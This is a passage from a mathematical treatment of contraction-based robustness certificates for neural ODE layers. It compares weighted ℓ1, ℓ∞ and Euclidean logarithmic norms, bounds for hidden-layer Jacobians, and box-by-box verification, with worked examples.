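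That follow-up replaces the shift with its minimal weight change, which lowers the largest μ2(DW) found by the search to a target δ. The team allows a positive δ because they expect strict contraction to reduce accuracy too much. They train a standard network, modify W and freeze it, then retrain the other parameters with the norm of the last layer fixed at 1. On MNIST at ε = 0.06, the accuracy was 49.5% for the standard network, 75.3% with the shift and 83.7% with the minimal change. On the CIFAR-10 photographs at ε = 0.006, the accuracies were 32.1%, 43.3% and 47.3%, respectively.

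The minimal change also avoided the shift's loss of accuracy on clean MNIST images, reaching 97.7% compared with 91.0% for the shift. However, De Marinis and Guglielmi chose δ by cross-validation separately for each attack size. The 97.7% on clean images and the 83.7% under attack may therefore come from different networks, and a single network would probably be less accurate on at least one of the two.

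## Choosing the norm and its weights

The same layer can be contracting in one norm and expanding in another, so a verifier has to choose a norm before using any of the formulas above. The choice depends first on the perturbation. If an attacker may shift each pixel by at most ε, the set of possible attacks is a ball in the ℓ∞ norm, and a certificate in another norm usually needs a conversion factor. Davydov and colleagues add that in large systems the ℓ∞ norm may capture the effect of bounded perturbations more accurately. The verifier then considers the form of the layer, using ℓ∞ for the firing-rate form and ℓ1 for the Hopfield form, and finally chooses the weights. The weights rescale the coordinates, which can turn a positive bound into a negative one but introduces another conversion factor.

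### Weighted norms

Any invertible matrix R defines a weighted norm ‖Rx‖, which is the original norm of z = Rx. If dx/dt = Ax, then dz/dt = RAR⁻¹z, so the weighted logarithmic norm of A is μ(RAR⁻¹). If the original norm is Euclidean, the weighted norm is √(xᵀPx) with P = RᵀR.

For a diagonal R, the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ formulas stay almost as simple as before. With positive weights η_i they are:

- for the norm max_i |x_i|/η_i, the maximum over rows i of a_ii + Σ |a_ij| η_j/η_i, summing over j ≠ i
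- for the norm Σ η_i|x_i|, the maximum over columns j of a_jj + Σ |a_ij| η_i/η_j, summing over i ≠ j

The weights do not change the diagonal entries. In the ℓ∞ case, raising η_1 shrinks the off-diagonal terms in row 1 and enlarges those in column 1, so the best weights balance the two effects.

### Finding the best diagonal weights

Let Â be the Metzler majorant of A, the matrix that keeps the diagonal of A and replaces every other entry with its absolute value. The weighted ℓ∞ logarithmic norm is at most b exactly when

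Âη ≤ bη,

where the inequality holds in every coordinate. For the weighted ℓ1 norm, the transpose of Â takes its place. Davydov and colleagues use this to turn the choice of weights into a search that a computer can finish reliably. For a fixed b, the inequalities are linear in η, so a linear program can decide whether suitable weights exist, and the weights that satisfy them form a convex set. A function with this property for every b is quasiconvex. If some weights achieve b, they also achieve every larger value, so the verifier can bisect on b, starting from the interval between −‖A‖ and ‖A‖. Multiplying all the weights by the same number changes nothing, so the program can require η_i ≥ 1 and avoid strict inequalities. As with the Euclidean multipliers, the verifier should recompute the bound from the weights that the solver returns.

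For a single matrix, we can find the best weights without a search. The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ formulas use only the absolute values of the off-diagonal entries, so A and Â have the same weighted logarithmic norm. No logarithmic norm of Â is smaller than its spectral abscissa α(Â). If v is a positive eigenvector with Âv = α(Â)v, then the weights η = v make every row of the ℓ∞ formula equal to α(Â). The best bound over all diagonal weights is therefore α(Â), attained in the ℓ∞ norm with the right eigenvector as weights and in the ℓ1 norm with the left eigenvector.

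This works only if the eigenvector is strictly positive. *Stabilising the Metzler matrices with applications to dynamical systems* (2019) states that the eigenvector is strictly positive if all off-diagonal entries of Â are positive, but may have zero entries otherwise. For example, the matrix with rows (−1, 10) and (0, −1) has an eigenvector with a zero entry. Its spectral abscissa is −1, but the weighted ℓ∞ bound is −1 + 10η_2/η_1, which approaches −1 as η_2/η_1 approaches 0 but never reaches it. To avoid zero entries, Davydov and colleagues add a small δ to every entry of the matrix before computing the eigenvector. With δ = 0.001, the weights are in the ratio 100 to 1, and the bound is −0.9.

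The 2019 paper also proves that the spectral abscissa of a Metzler matrix cannot decrease when an entry increases. A verifier who knows the network's weights only to within some tolerance can therefore use the largest possible diagonal entries and the largest possible absolute values off the diagonal.

### One set of weights for all slopes

A layer needs a single norm that works for every slope matrix. For a uniform leak c and slopes in [d1, d2] with d1 ≥ 0, Davydov and colleagues show that the best bound for the firing-rate form in ℓ∞ and for the Hopfield form in ℓ1 is

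−c + the larger of d1α(Ŵ) and d2α(Ŵ).

If the leak rates differ but are all positive and the slopes lie in [0, 1], the best bound is the larger of −min c_i and α(−C + Ŵ). No choice of weights can lower the first term. In other cases, the linear program must include the inequalities for both matrices in the closed formula.

For the other two pairings, the two matrices in the closed formula differ only on the diagonal. Taking the larger diagonal entry in each row and the absolute values of the off-diagonal entries gives one Metzler matrix. Its spectral abscissa is the best bound, so an eigenvalue computation can again replace the linear programs.

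The two-unit layer from the section on ℓ1 and ℓ∞ shows how much the weights can matter. Its matrix W has rows (−1, 1.5) and (0.5, 0.2), with C = I and slopes in [0, 1].

| Layer and norm | Unweighted bound | Best diagonal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Firing-rate, ℓ∞ | −0.3 | −0.346 |
| Firing-rate, ℓ1 | 0.7 | −0.028 |
| Hopfield, ℓ∞ | 0.5 | −0.028 |
| Hopfield, ℓ1 | 0.7 | −0.346 |

Three of the four unweighted bounds are positive, but weights exist that make all four negative. The value −0.346 appears in both suitable pairings because W and its transpose have the same eigenvalues, and so do their majorants.

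### The search for P in the Euclidean norm

For a single matrix A, the best weighted Euclidean bound is at least as good as the best diagonally weighted ℓ1 or ℓ∞ bound, even if the Euclidean weight P must also be diagonal. If P can be any positive definite matrix, then by Lyapunov's theorem we can choose it to make the weighted Euclidean logarithmic norm arbitrarily close to α(A), which is never larger than α(Â).

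For a layer, a single P again has to work for all slopes, and the verifier uses the semidefinite condition from the previous section. Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Contracting Neural Networks*, tabulate this condition for both layer forms with C = I, in terms of P and a diagonal matrix Q of multipliers. They show that W passes the firing-rate test for some P and Q if and only if its transpose passes the Hopfield test for some other pair. That pair can be the inverses of P and Q, so the rate and the condition number of P stay the same. Therefore, unlike ℓ1 and ℓ∞, the Euclidean norm with a free choice of P does not generally favour one layer form. However, each step of the bisection requires solving a semidefinite program instead of a linear one.

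### A layer that favours ℓ∞

In the plain layer dx/dt = σ(Ax), suppose A has rows (−2, 1) and (2, −3) and the slopes of σ lie in [m, 1]. How small can m be before the certificate fails?

Both rows of A sum to −1, so the ℓ∞ bound is −m, and the layer is contracting for every m > 0. Diagonal weights cannot improve this bound, because A equals its own majorant, its spectral abscissa is −1, and the corresponding eigenvector has equal entries.

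In the unweighted Euclidean norm, the symmetric part of DA has the rows (−2s_1, s_1/2 + s_2) and (s_1/2 + s_2, −3s_2). It is negative definite when its determinant is positive, which means

s_1² − 20s_1s_2 + 4s_2² < 0.

The ratio s_1/s_2 must therefore lie between 10 − 4√6 ≈ 0.202 and 10 + 4√6 ≈ 19.8. With slopes in [m, 1], the ratio ranges from m to 1/m. The lower limit is more restrictive, so the Euclidean certificate requires m > 0.202, and the worst slope matrix is diag(m, 1).

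Guglielmi and colleagues found the same threshold but named diag(1, m) as the worst matrix. For diag(1, m), the logarithmic norm stays negative down to m ≈ 0.051. At m = 0.1 it is −0.11, which suggests contraction, but diag(0.1, 1) gives +0.15. Their general upper bound on the threshold, 1 − |μ2(A)|/‖A‖2, is correct but gives only 0.778 here.

The ℓ1 norm does even worse. With the best diagonal weights, the bound is the spectral abscissa of the matrix with rows (−2m, 1) and (2, −3m), because the worst case combines the weakest self-inhibition with the strongest connections. The bound is negative only when 6m² > 2, or m > 1/√3 ≈ 0.577. The table also includes the unweighted ℓ1 norm and two choices of P.

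| Norm | Certifies contraction for |
|---|---|
| ℓ∞, unweighted | every m > 0 |
| ℓ2, P with rows (4, −2) and (−2, 3) | every m > 0 |
| ℓ2, P = diag(2, 1) | m > 0.101 |
| ℓ2, unweighted | m > 0.202 |
| ℓ1, best diagonal weights | m > 0.577 |
| ℓ1, unweighted | no m below 1 |

The full matrix P is the negative of the symmetric matrix obtained by doubling the first row of A. It works because PDA is symmetric and negative definite for every positive slope matrix D. The guaranteed rate is m, the same as in ℓ∞, but converting the bound to Euclidean distance multiplies it by 1.97 for this P and by √2 for ℓ∞ in two dimensions. So for this layer, the ℓ∞ certificate is better than the one from this P, even against a Euclidean attack.

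A diagonal P can always match the best ℓ∞ bound for a single matrix. It fails for small m because the weights that suit each DA differ too much for one set to work for all of them.

### A matrix that favours the Euclidean norm

Now let A have the rows (−1, −1) and (2, −1). Its symmetric part has the rows (−1, 0.5) and (0.5, −1), so μ2(A) = −0.5. With P = diag(2, 1), the Euclidean bound improves to −1, the spectral abscissa of A and therefore the best possible bound.

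The Metzler majorant of A has rows (−1, 1) and (2, −1), and its spectral abscissa is √2 − 1 ≈ 0.414. No diagonal weights bring the ℓ1 or ℓ∞ bound for A below this value. Davydov and colleagues use A to show that these two norms can fail where the Euclidean norm succeeds. In the layer dx/dt = σ(Ax) with slopes between m and 1, the slope matrix D = I rules out an ℓ1 or ℓ∞ certificate with diagonal weights, however close m is to 1. The unweighted Euclidean norm certifies the layer when m exceeds 4 − 2√3 ≈ 0.536. Adding a leak to the layer can make an ℓ∞ certificate possible, but the leak must exceed 0.414 even when every slope equals 1.

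Non-diagonal weights can sometimes make a failed ℓ∞ certificate work. *Non-Euclidean Contraction Theory for Monotone and Positive Systems* (2021) gives a two-state example whose unweighted ℓ∞ logarithmic norm is 0.2. Exponential stability can still be proved using the norm ‖Rx‖∞, where R has rows (−1, 1) and (1, 1), and a variant of the logarithmic norm for monotone systems (those that preserve the order of their states). But general weights are harder to find, because R must satisfy RA = BR for some matrix B with μ∞(B) ≤ b. Both matrices in the product BR are unknown, so the search is no longer a linear program for fixed b.

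### The eigenvalue cone

For the matrix with rows (−1, −1) and (2, −1), even general weights are no use. Kuang and Lin (2026), in *Incremental stability in p=1 and p=∞*, prove that a diagonalisable 2×2 matrix has a nonpositive logarithmic norm in some weighted ℓ1 or ℓ∞ norm, with any invertible R, if and only if its eigenvalues α ± βi satisfy

|β| ≤ −α.

These eigenvalues fill the cone within 45° of the negative real axis in the complex plane. The extra condition is equivalent to the determinant being at most half the square of the trace. The Euclidean norm has no such restriction, since any diagonalisable matrix with α ≤ 0 is nonexpansive for a suitable P.

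One direction of the proof uses a change of coordinates. A matrix with eigenvalues α ± βi is similar to the matrix with rows (α, β) and (−β, α), whose μ1 and μ∞ both equal α + |β|. If the eigenvalues are real, it is similar to a diagonal matrix.

For the other direction, suppose that B = RAR⁻¹ has μ1(B) ≤ 0 and complex eigenvalues. Its diagonal entries are then nonpositive, and each is at least as large in absolute value as the off-diagonal entry in its column. Hence |b_12 b_21| ≤ b_11 b_22, and the determinant satisfies

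α² + β² = b_11 b_22 − b_12 b_21 ≤ 2b_11 b_22.

The two diagonal entries add up to 2α, so their product is at most α². This gives β² ≤ α². The ℓ∞ case follows by transposing B.

With the shift rule, the theorem also gives the best achievable rate. The eigenvalues of A − bI lie in the cone exactly when b ≥ α + |β| for every eigenvalue α + iβ of A, so no weighted ℓ1 or ℓ∞ norm can give a bound below the largest α + |β|. The matrix above has eigenvalues −1 ± √2i, so its limit is √2 − 1, which the diagonal weights already reach.

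The shape of the unit ball explains why rotation causes the trouble. In the plane, the unit ball of a weighted ℓ∞ norm is a parallelogram, and contraction means that the flow points into it at every boundary point. For the square with corners (±1, ±1) and a flow that spirals inwards, the velocity at a corner must point into a right angle, so it can be at most 45° from the direction of the centre. A stronger rotation carries the corner out of the square before the decay can pull it in. The Euclidean unit ball is bounded by a circle, which has no corners, so an inward spiral points into it however strong the rotation is. Kuang and Lin make the same point through isometries, the linear maps that preserve length. In the Euclidean norm these include all rotations and form a family of dimension n(n − 1)/2, whereas in ℓ1 and ℓ∞ they are only permutations of the coordinates, with possible sign changes.

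This restriction matters for models of physical systems. A damped oscillator has eigenvalues inside the cone only if its damping ratio is at least 1/√2, about 0.71. With less damping, it is still stable and contracting for a suitable P, but it is not contracting in any weighted ℓ1 or ℓ∞ norm. Kuang and Lin suggest that this is why the literature on ℓ1 and ℓ∞ contraction has few concrete examples, since the laws of mechanics are symmetric under rotation.

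They leave higher dimensions open, but the cone cannot be the whole answer there. Let

A = rows (−1, 1, 0), (0, −1, 1) and (−1, 0, −1).

Every row gives 0 in the ℓ∞ formula, so μ∞(A) = 0. Yet A has the eigenvalues −0.5 ± 0.866i, which lie outside the cone. The plane of rotation cuts the cube in a regular hexagon, whose corners allow eigenvalues to deviate by up to 60° from the negative real axis. In more than two dimensions, eigenvalues outside the cone therefore suggest that ℓ1 and ℓ∞ may fail, but do not prove it. If the matrix is diagonalisable, eigenvalues inside the cone still guarantee that suitable weights exist in any dimension, because the change of coordinates works separately for each complex-conjugate pair.

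A designer can also learn the weights together with the network. Kuang and Lin prove that a Lipschitz vector field is nonexpansive in the norm ‖Rx‖, for ℓ1 or ℓ∞, if and only if it has the form

f(x) = −γx + R⁻¹φ(Rx),

where φ has a Lipschitz constant of at most γ in the unweighted norm. In a planar test with 20 pairs of start and end points, they trained φ, a network with 40 hidden units, and the weight matrix at the same time by gradient descent. The weights adapted to the data, and the form of the model guaranteed that it stayed nonexpansive throughout.

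### What a change of norm costs

To convert a certificate, the verifier bounds the initial difference in the new norm, applies the exponential factor there, and converts the final difference back. The ordinary norms satisfy

‖x‖∞ ≤ ‖x‖2 ≤ √n ‖x‖∞.

If the attack and the final distance are measured in ℓ∞ but the rate holds in ℓ2, converting the attack to ℓ2 multiplies the bound by √n, and converting the final distance back to ℓ∞ adds no factor. If the norms are swapped, the √n comes from the second conversion instead. For the 64-dimensional flow in the MNIST experiment of Guglielmi and colleagues, √n is 8. Between ℓ1 and ℓ∞ the factor is n, or 64.

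If the attack is bounded in the ℓ∞ norm and the final distance is measured in the Euclidean norm, the bound includes a factor of √n whichever of the two norms is used to compute the rate. If the attack is Euclidean and the final distance is in ℓ∞, the factor doesn't appear with either choice. In both cases, the verifier can choose between the two norms by comparing only their rates.

The factor max η/min η for diagonal weights comes on top of this, but it is often pessimistic, because it assumes that the attack enters through the most sensitive coordinate and that the output reads the least sensitive one. Suppose the attacker can shift coordinate i by at most δ_i and a classifier decides by the sign of wᵀx(T) plus a constant. A rate b in the weighted ℓ∞ norm then limits the change in the score to

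max_i (δ_i/η_i) · e^(bT) · Σ |w_i|η_i.

For the matrix with rows (−1, 10) and (0, −1) and weights 100 and 1, max η/min η is 100. If the classifier uses only the second coordinate and δ_1 = δ_2, the formula has no conversion factor.

### When a faster rate repays its cost

Suppose the original norm gives the bound e^(b_1T), and another norm gives Ke^(b_2T) with a conversion factor K > 1 and a smaller b_2. The second bound is better when

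T > ln K/(b_1 − b_2).

For K = 8, ln K is about 2.08. Changing the norm is therefore justified only if it lowers the rate by at least 2.08 for a flow that runs for one unit of time, or by at least 0.42 for one that runs for five. Because the required reduction grows with ln K, it stays moderate in large models. With 784 coordinates, K is 28 and the rate must fall by at least 3.33 at T = 1.

In the Hopfield example above, the best norm changes twice as T grows. Suppose the attack and the final distance are both measured in ℓ∞. The optimal ℓ∞ weights, 1.54 and 1, introduce a factor of 1.54 into the bound, while the optimal ℓ1 weights, 1 and 3.31, introduce a factor of 4.31.

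| Norm | Rate | Bound at T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, unweighted | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.65 | 12.2 |
| ℓ∞, weighted | −0.028 | 1.52 | 1.50 | 1.34 |
| ℓ1, weighted | −0.346 | 3.62 | 3.05 | 0.76 |

The weighted ℓ∞ norm gives the smallest bound from T ≈ 0.8 to T ≈ 3.2, and the weighted ℓ1 norm gives the smallest bound after that. All three bounds are valid at all times, so the verifier can compute each one and report the smallest.

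The weights with the best rate therefore do not always give the best bound for a given T. For the matrix with rows (−1, 10) and (0, −1), weights in the ratio K to 1 give the bound Ke^((−1 + 10/K)T), which is smallest at K = 10T. At T = 1 this minimum is 10, and the true growth factor is 4.05. The unweighted bound is e^9, about 8,100, and the ratio of 100 that brought the rate down to −0.9 gives about 41. In general, the verifier can add the linear constraint 1 ≤ η_i ≤ K to the search, find the smallest b for each of several values of K, and keep the pair with the smallest Ke^(bT).

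A persistent disturbance changes the comparison because the conversion factor K applies to every new error, and the most recent errors have had no time to decay. If both rates are negative, the eventual bounds on the effect of a disturbance of size ε are ε/|b_1| from the original norm and Kε/|b_2| from the other, so the other norm gives the smaller eventual bound only if |b_2| > K|b_1|. With K = 8, b_1 = −0.5 and b_2 = −2, the other norm gives the better bound on the effect of the initial difference after about 1.4 time units, but its eventual bound for the disturbance is 4ε, compared with 2ε from the original norm.

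## Vector fields with hidden layers, and bounds that hold only in a region

The closed formulas for the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms apply when the activation function acts directly on the state or directly on the velocity. A vector field with a hidden layer has weights on both sides of the activation:

dx/dt = −Cx + W2σ(W1x + b).

The state has n coordinates and the hidden layer has m units, so W1 is m×n and W2 is n×m. The Jacobian is −C + W2DW1, where D is the slope matrix.

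### A slope matrix between two weight matrices

Write p_ik for the entries of W2, q_kj for those of W1 and s_k for the slope of hidden unit k. In the ℓ∞ norm, row i of the Jacobian contributes

−c_i + Σ_k p_ik s_k q_ki + Σ_{j≠i} |Σ_k p_ik s_k q_kj|.

Every slope now appears in every term. Raising s_k may lower the diagonal entry while enlarging some off-diagonal entries and cancelling others, so the terms can no longer be maximised separately.

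The absolute values can be removed by writing each |a| as the larger of a and −a. This means choosing a sign e_j = ±1 for every column, with e_i fixed at 1. For given signs the expression is linear in the slopes, so with slopes in [0, 1] the worst s_k is 1 if p_ik(W1e)_k is positive and 0 otherwise. The exact maximum for row i is therefore

−c_i + the maximum over e of Σ_k max(0, p_ik(W1e)_k).

Evaluating this requires 2^(n−1) sign vectors per row, however wide the hidden layer is. That is feasible with 20 coordinates (524,288 vectors per row) but not with 64. The problem is NP-hard, so an efficient method that works for all weights is unlikely to exist.

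Consider the two-unit example

W1 = rows (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), W2 = rows (1, 1) and (−1, 1), C = 0.5I,

with slopes in [0, 1]. Multiplying out gives

W2DW1 = rows (−s_1 − s_2, s_1 − s_2) and (s_1 − s_2, −s_1 − s_2).

Both rows contribute −(s_1 + s_2) + |s_1 − s_2|, which equals −2 times the smaller slope. This has a maximum of 0, so the one-sided Lipschitz constant is exactly −0.5. No other norm gives a better global constant, because the Jacobian is −0.5I when both units are off.

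This calculation is exact for the network because W1 is invertible and every pattern of slopes can occur. When the hidden layer is wider than the state, as it usually is, many patterns cannot occur, so the maximum over all slopes may be too high. For example, ten ReLU units on a two-dimensional state divide the plane into at most 56 regions, so at least 968 of the 1,024 on-off patterns are impossible.

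### Upper bounds for one hidden layer

**Entrywise intervals.** The simplest valid method bounds each entry of the Jacobian separately. In the example, the diagonal entries of W2DW1 lie in [−2, 0] and the off-diagonal entries in [−1, 1]. Taking the largest diagonal value and the largest absolute off-diagonal value gives a bound of −0.5 + 0 + 1 = +0.5. This bound is loose because it uses different slopes for different entries. The diagonal is 0 only if both units are off, whereas the off-diagonal entry is ±1 only if one of them is on.

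**One hidden unit at a time.** W2DW1 is a sum of m matrices, one for each hidden unit, and subadditivity lets us bound their contributions separately. With slopes in [0, 1], row i is at most

−c_i + Σ_k max(0, p_ik q_ki + |p_ik| Σ_{j≠i} |q_kj|).

In the example, each unit contributes −1 + 1 = 0 to each row, so this bound is −0.5, the exact value. The bound accounts for entries that share a slope but ignores cancellation between different units. If two units contribute 1 and −1 to the same off-diagonal entry and nothing to the diagonal, the entrywise bound for that row is 1 and the unit-by-unit bound is 2 (before subtracting the leak). Both bounds take little compute, so a verifier can calculate both and keep the smaller one in each row.

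**Midpoint plus radius.** As with a single layer, D differs from ½I by a matrix of norm at most ½, so in the Euclidean norm

μ2(−C + W2DW1) ≤ μ2(−C + ½W2W1) + ½‖W2‖2‖W1‖2.

In the example, ½W2W1 = −I and both weight matrices have norm √2, so the bound is −1.5 + 1 = −0.5. Computing the radius entry by entry gives a weaker bound of −1.5 + 2 = +0.5, because each entry of the Jacobian can differ from its midpoint by up to 1 and the 2×2 matrix of ones has norm 2.

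**Lipschitz bound plus leak.** If the network has Lipschitz constant L and every coordinate has leak c, the bound is L − c. The product of the layers' ℓ∞ norms gives L = 2 × 2 = 4 and a bound of +3.5. The exact Lipschitz constant is 2, because ‖W2DW1‖∞ is twice the larger slope, but using it lowers the bound only to +1.5. Since L cannot be negative, only the leak can make the bound negative and so prove contraction.

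**Semidefinite bounds.** The Euclidean condition for a single layer extends to a hidden layer if the upper off-diagonal block is replaced by PW2 + W1ᵀT and the lower one by its transpose. In the example, W2 = −W1ᵀ, so both blocks are zero when P = T = I, and the condition holds for b = −0.5.

The table gives the factor by which each bound lets the separation grow over T = 2.

| Method | Norm | Rate | Factor at T = 2 |
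|---|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms, minus leak | ℓ∞ | 3.5 | 1,097 |
| Exact Lipschitz constant, minus leak | ℓ∞ | 1.5 | 20 |
| Entrywise intervals | ℓ∞ | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| Midpoint plus entrywise radius | ℓ2 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| Midpoint plus ½‖W2‖‖W1‖ | ℓ2 | −0.5 | 0.37 |
| Semidefinite condition | ℓ2 | −0.5 | 0.37 |
| One hidden unit at a time | ℓ∞ | −0.5 | 0.37 |
| Exact | ℓ∞ | −0.5 | 0.37 |

The example is unusually symmetric, and three methods that need little or moderate computation are exact on it. The ranking of the looser methods holds more generally. In the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms, entrywise intervals never give a worse bound than the product of layer norms, because the absolute value of each entry of W2DW1 is at most the corresponding entry of |W2||W1|.

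### More than one hidden layer

With two hidden layers the Jacobian is −C + W3D2W2D1W1. Interval propagation starts from the entries of D1W1, multiplies by W2, then by the slope intervals in D2, then by W3, keeping a lower and an upper bound for every entry. The row or column formula then uses the upper ends of the diagonal intervals and the largest absolute values off the diagonal. The intervals widen with depth because each multiplication does not track which entries share a slope. *Verifying nonlinear analog and mixed-signal circuits with inputs* (2018) uses such an interval matrix over a compact convex set, then bounds the largest eigenvalue of its symmetric part to get a separation bound in the Euclidean norm.

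The semidefinite condition gains one block per hidden layer. In LipSDP the blocks form a chain, because each layer's inequality involves only that layer and the one before it. Syed and Hu use this structure to eliminate one layer at a time, and one of their variants replaces the largest singular value at each step with sums of absolute entries. For the one-sided constant, the velocity acts on the state itself, so an extra block PW3 couples the last hidden layer to the state and turns the chain into a ring. Their recursion would have to carry the state's block through every step.

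If the verifier uses only a Lipschitz bound, rescaling the hidden units can improve it with little computation. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's output unchanged but alters the norms of the layers. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, tried this on a three-layer ReLU network of width 100 trained on MNIST. The product of the Euclidean layer norms was 26.78, and a semidefinite method gave a bound of 17.88. The best rescaling they found lowered the product to 21.94, closing just over half of the gap. If such a network were the learned part of a vector field, proving contraction with even the smallest of these bounds would require a leak of almost 18.

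None of the bounds so far depend on the biases, and this can make them loose. Kuang and colleagues prove that for some networks with one input, one output and d hidden tanh or ReLU units, changing only the biases moves the true Lipschitz constant between 0 and a value proportional to d. The biases determine whether the units reach their steepest slopes at the same state or at different ones. A bound that covers every slope pattern must be large enough for the worst case.

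Their simplest example is a ReLU unit y = ReLU(1000x) followed by z = ReLU(−1000y). The product bound is one million, but z is always 0. A verifier that first bounds each unit's input finds this, because y is never negative and so the second unit never switches on. Bounding the units' inputs over a limited region also improves most of the bounds above.

### The structure theorem

In ℓ1 and ℓ∞, the "Lipschitz bound plus leak" method loses nothing if the verifier chooses the leak correctly. This follows from the structure theorem of Kuang and Lin, which the previous section gave for weighted norms. Without weights, it says that a Lipschitz vector field f is non-expanding if and only if

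f(x) = −γx + φ(x)

for some γ ≥ 0 and some map φ whose Lipschitz constant in the same norm is at most γ.

One direction follows from the shift rule, since μ(Df) = −γ + μ(Dφ) ≤ −γ + ‖Dφ‖ ≤ 0. For the other direction, choose γ so large that every diagonal entry of Df(x) + γI is nonnegative at every state. A finite γ is enough because f is Lipschitz. Now set φ(x) = f(x) + γx. The identity that made Euler steps exact in these two norms, with h = 1/γ, then gives

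‖Dφ‖∞ = μ∞(Dφ) = γ + μ∞(Df) ≤ γ.

The same steps prove the ℓ1 case.

The argument does not need the constant to be 0. For any sufficiently large γ, it gives

osL(f) = Lip(f + γx) − γ,

so a tool that computes ℓ∞ Lipschitz constants can also compute one-sided constants. In the two-unit example, the diagonal of the full Jacobian never falls below −2.5. With γ = 2.5, φ(x) = 2x + W2σ(W1x + b) has Lipschitz constant 2, and 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 is the exact answer. The earlier attempt gave +1.5 because it used only the model's own leak of 0.5 as γ.

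Even with the theorem, a hidden layer is still difficult to bound. Bounding φ by 2 plus the product of the layer norms gives 2 + 4 − 2.5 = 3.5 again. To benefit from the theorem, the method has to use the cancellation between the term 2x and the network.

The statement is false in the Euclidean norm. The rotation with velocity (−10x2, 10x1) preserves distances, but adding γx to the velocity gives a map with Lipschitz constant √(γ² + 100), which exceeds γ for every finite γ. The excess tends to 0 as γ grows, which is the limit in the definition of the logarithmic norm with h = 1/γ. In ℓ1 and ℓ∞, a finite γ attains that limit.

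The theorem lets a designer train a network without constraining its weights. The designer can take any network φ, compute an upper bound L on its ℓ1 or ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant, and use −Lx + φ(x) as the vector field. Every choice of weights then gives a non-expanding flow, and an extra leak c makes it contract at rate c. A loose L adds more decay than necessary, so Kuang and Lin use activation functions such as the absolute value, whose slope always has size 1, to keep the product bound close to the true constant.

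Kuang and Lin tested the ℓ∞ version on a model of opinions in a network of four people, dx/dt = −Cx + tanh(Ax), where A has nonnegative entries and each person's leak rate in C equals that person's row sum in A. The ℓ∞ logarithmic norm of the Jacobian is then at most 0, so the system is non-expanding. A model with 40 hidden units, trained on 100 pairs of initial and final states two time units apart, learned a flow whose trajectories converged to the origin, as those of the original system do. They describe the results as preliminary.

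### Slopes inside a box

Suppose the verifier knows that both trajectories stay in a box, with centre x̂ and half-width r_j in coordinate j. The input of hidden unit k then lies within

Σ_j |q_kj| r_j of (W1x̂ + b)_k.

These input ranges restrict the slopes. A ReLU unit has slope 1 if its range is positive, slope 0 if the range is negative, and slopes in [0, 1] only if the range contains zero. For tanh, the endpoints of the range, together with zero if it lies inside, determine the slope interval. For example, an input between 1 and 2 gives slopes between 0.07 and 0.42. In a deeper network, the verifier passes the output ranges to the next layer and repeats the calculation.

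The two-unit example shows the gain. With tanh, zero biases and a box of half-width r around the origin, the inputs of both units lie between −2r and 2r.

| Half-width r | Smallest slope | Exact ℓ∞ constant | Entrywise intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.786 | −2.07 | −1.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.420 | −1.34 | −0.76 |
| 1 | 0.071 | −0.64 | +0.29 |
| no limit | 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

In a small box the interval bound is nearly exact, because the slopes can differ only slightly from each other. The product of the layer norms stays at +3.5 in every row because it uses only the largest slope, which is 1 at the origin. The restriction to the box is also harmless here, because the origin is an equilibrium and the flow contracts in ℓ∞, so no trajectory leaves a box of equal half-widths centred on the origin.

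Splitting a large box into smaller ones has a similar effect. The verifier bounds μ on each part and uses the largest bound for the whole box. The separation theorem requires this maximum even if both trajectories spend most of their time in the part with the smallest bound, unless the verifier can also determine which parts the segment between them crosses.

### Following the flow with boxes

Most flows move too far for one small box to contain them until the final time, so we divide the time into steps and use a new box for each. Let the reference trajectory be the solution from the unperturbed input. At the start of a step of length h, let r be the radius, in the chosen norm, of a ball around the trajectory's current state that contains all perturbed states.

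1. Propose a convex box that contains the ball and leaves room for the movement during the step.
2. Bound the inputs of all hidden units over the box, and tighten their slope intervals.
3. Compute an upper bound b on μ(Df) over the box.
4. Form the tube: at time t after the start of the step, the ball of radius re^(bt) around the reference trajectory.
5. Check that the tube stays inside the box for the whole step. If it does, start the next step with radius re^(bh). If it does not, enlarge the box or shorten the step, and return to the second item.

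If all steps use the same norm, the final separation is at most the initial separation times the product of the factors e^(bh). The check in the last item has to cover the times between the start and end of the step and allow for numerical error in the reference trajectory.

To see what the steps gain, take the two-unit example with ReLU and both biases equal to 3. Start at (5, 0), with an uncertainty of 0.1 in each coordinate. At first both units are off and the state decays at rate 0.5. When x_1 reaches 3, after 1.02 time units, both switch on, and the state moves towards the equilibrium (2.4, 0) at rate 2.5. With four steps of length 0.5 the procedure gives:

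| Time | Reference x_1 | Hidden units | Exact rate over the slopes | Entrywise rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 5.00 to 3.89 | both off | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 3.89 to 3.03 | undecided | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 3.03 to 2.58 | undecided | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 2.58 to 2.45 | both on | −2.5 | −2.5 |

The exact rates give a combined factor of e^(−2), about 0.14, compared with 0.37 from the global constant. The entrywise rates give 0.37, although the global entrywise bound allowed the separation to grow by a factor of 2.7. Halving the steps to 0.25 shortens the undecided period and lowers the factor from the exact rates to 0.08. For very small differences, the true factor is 0.05. Even a crude formula can therefore produce a useful certificate if most units have fixed slopes most of the time.

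### Why the box needs checking

The bound b is valid only while the trajectories are in the box, and the verifier uses b to show that they stay there. The check in the last item keeps this argument from being circular. Suppose some perturbed trajectory left the box, and consider the first time it reached the boundary. Until then it was inside the box, so the separation theorem applied and the trajectory was in the tube. But the tube lies strictly inside the box, so the trajectory could not have been on the boundary.

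Without the check, the reasoning really is circular. Take the scalar field

dx/dt = x + 2ReLU(x − 1) − 2ReLU(−x − 1),

whose slope is 1 for |x| < 1 and 3 further out. The reference trajectory is the equilibrium at 0, the initial uncertainty is 0.25, and the final time is 2. If the verifier proposes the box |x| ≤ 1, then b = 1 and the final radius appears to be 0.25e² ≈ 1.85. The reference trajectory never leaves the box, so nothing looks wrong. Yet the tube passes 1 at t ≈ 1.39, and a trajectory that starts at 0.25 ends at 2.77.

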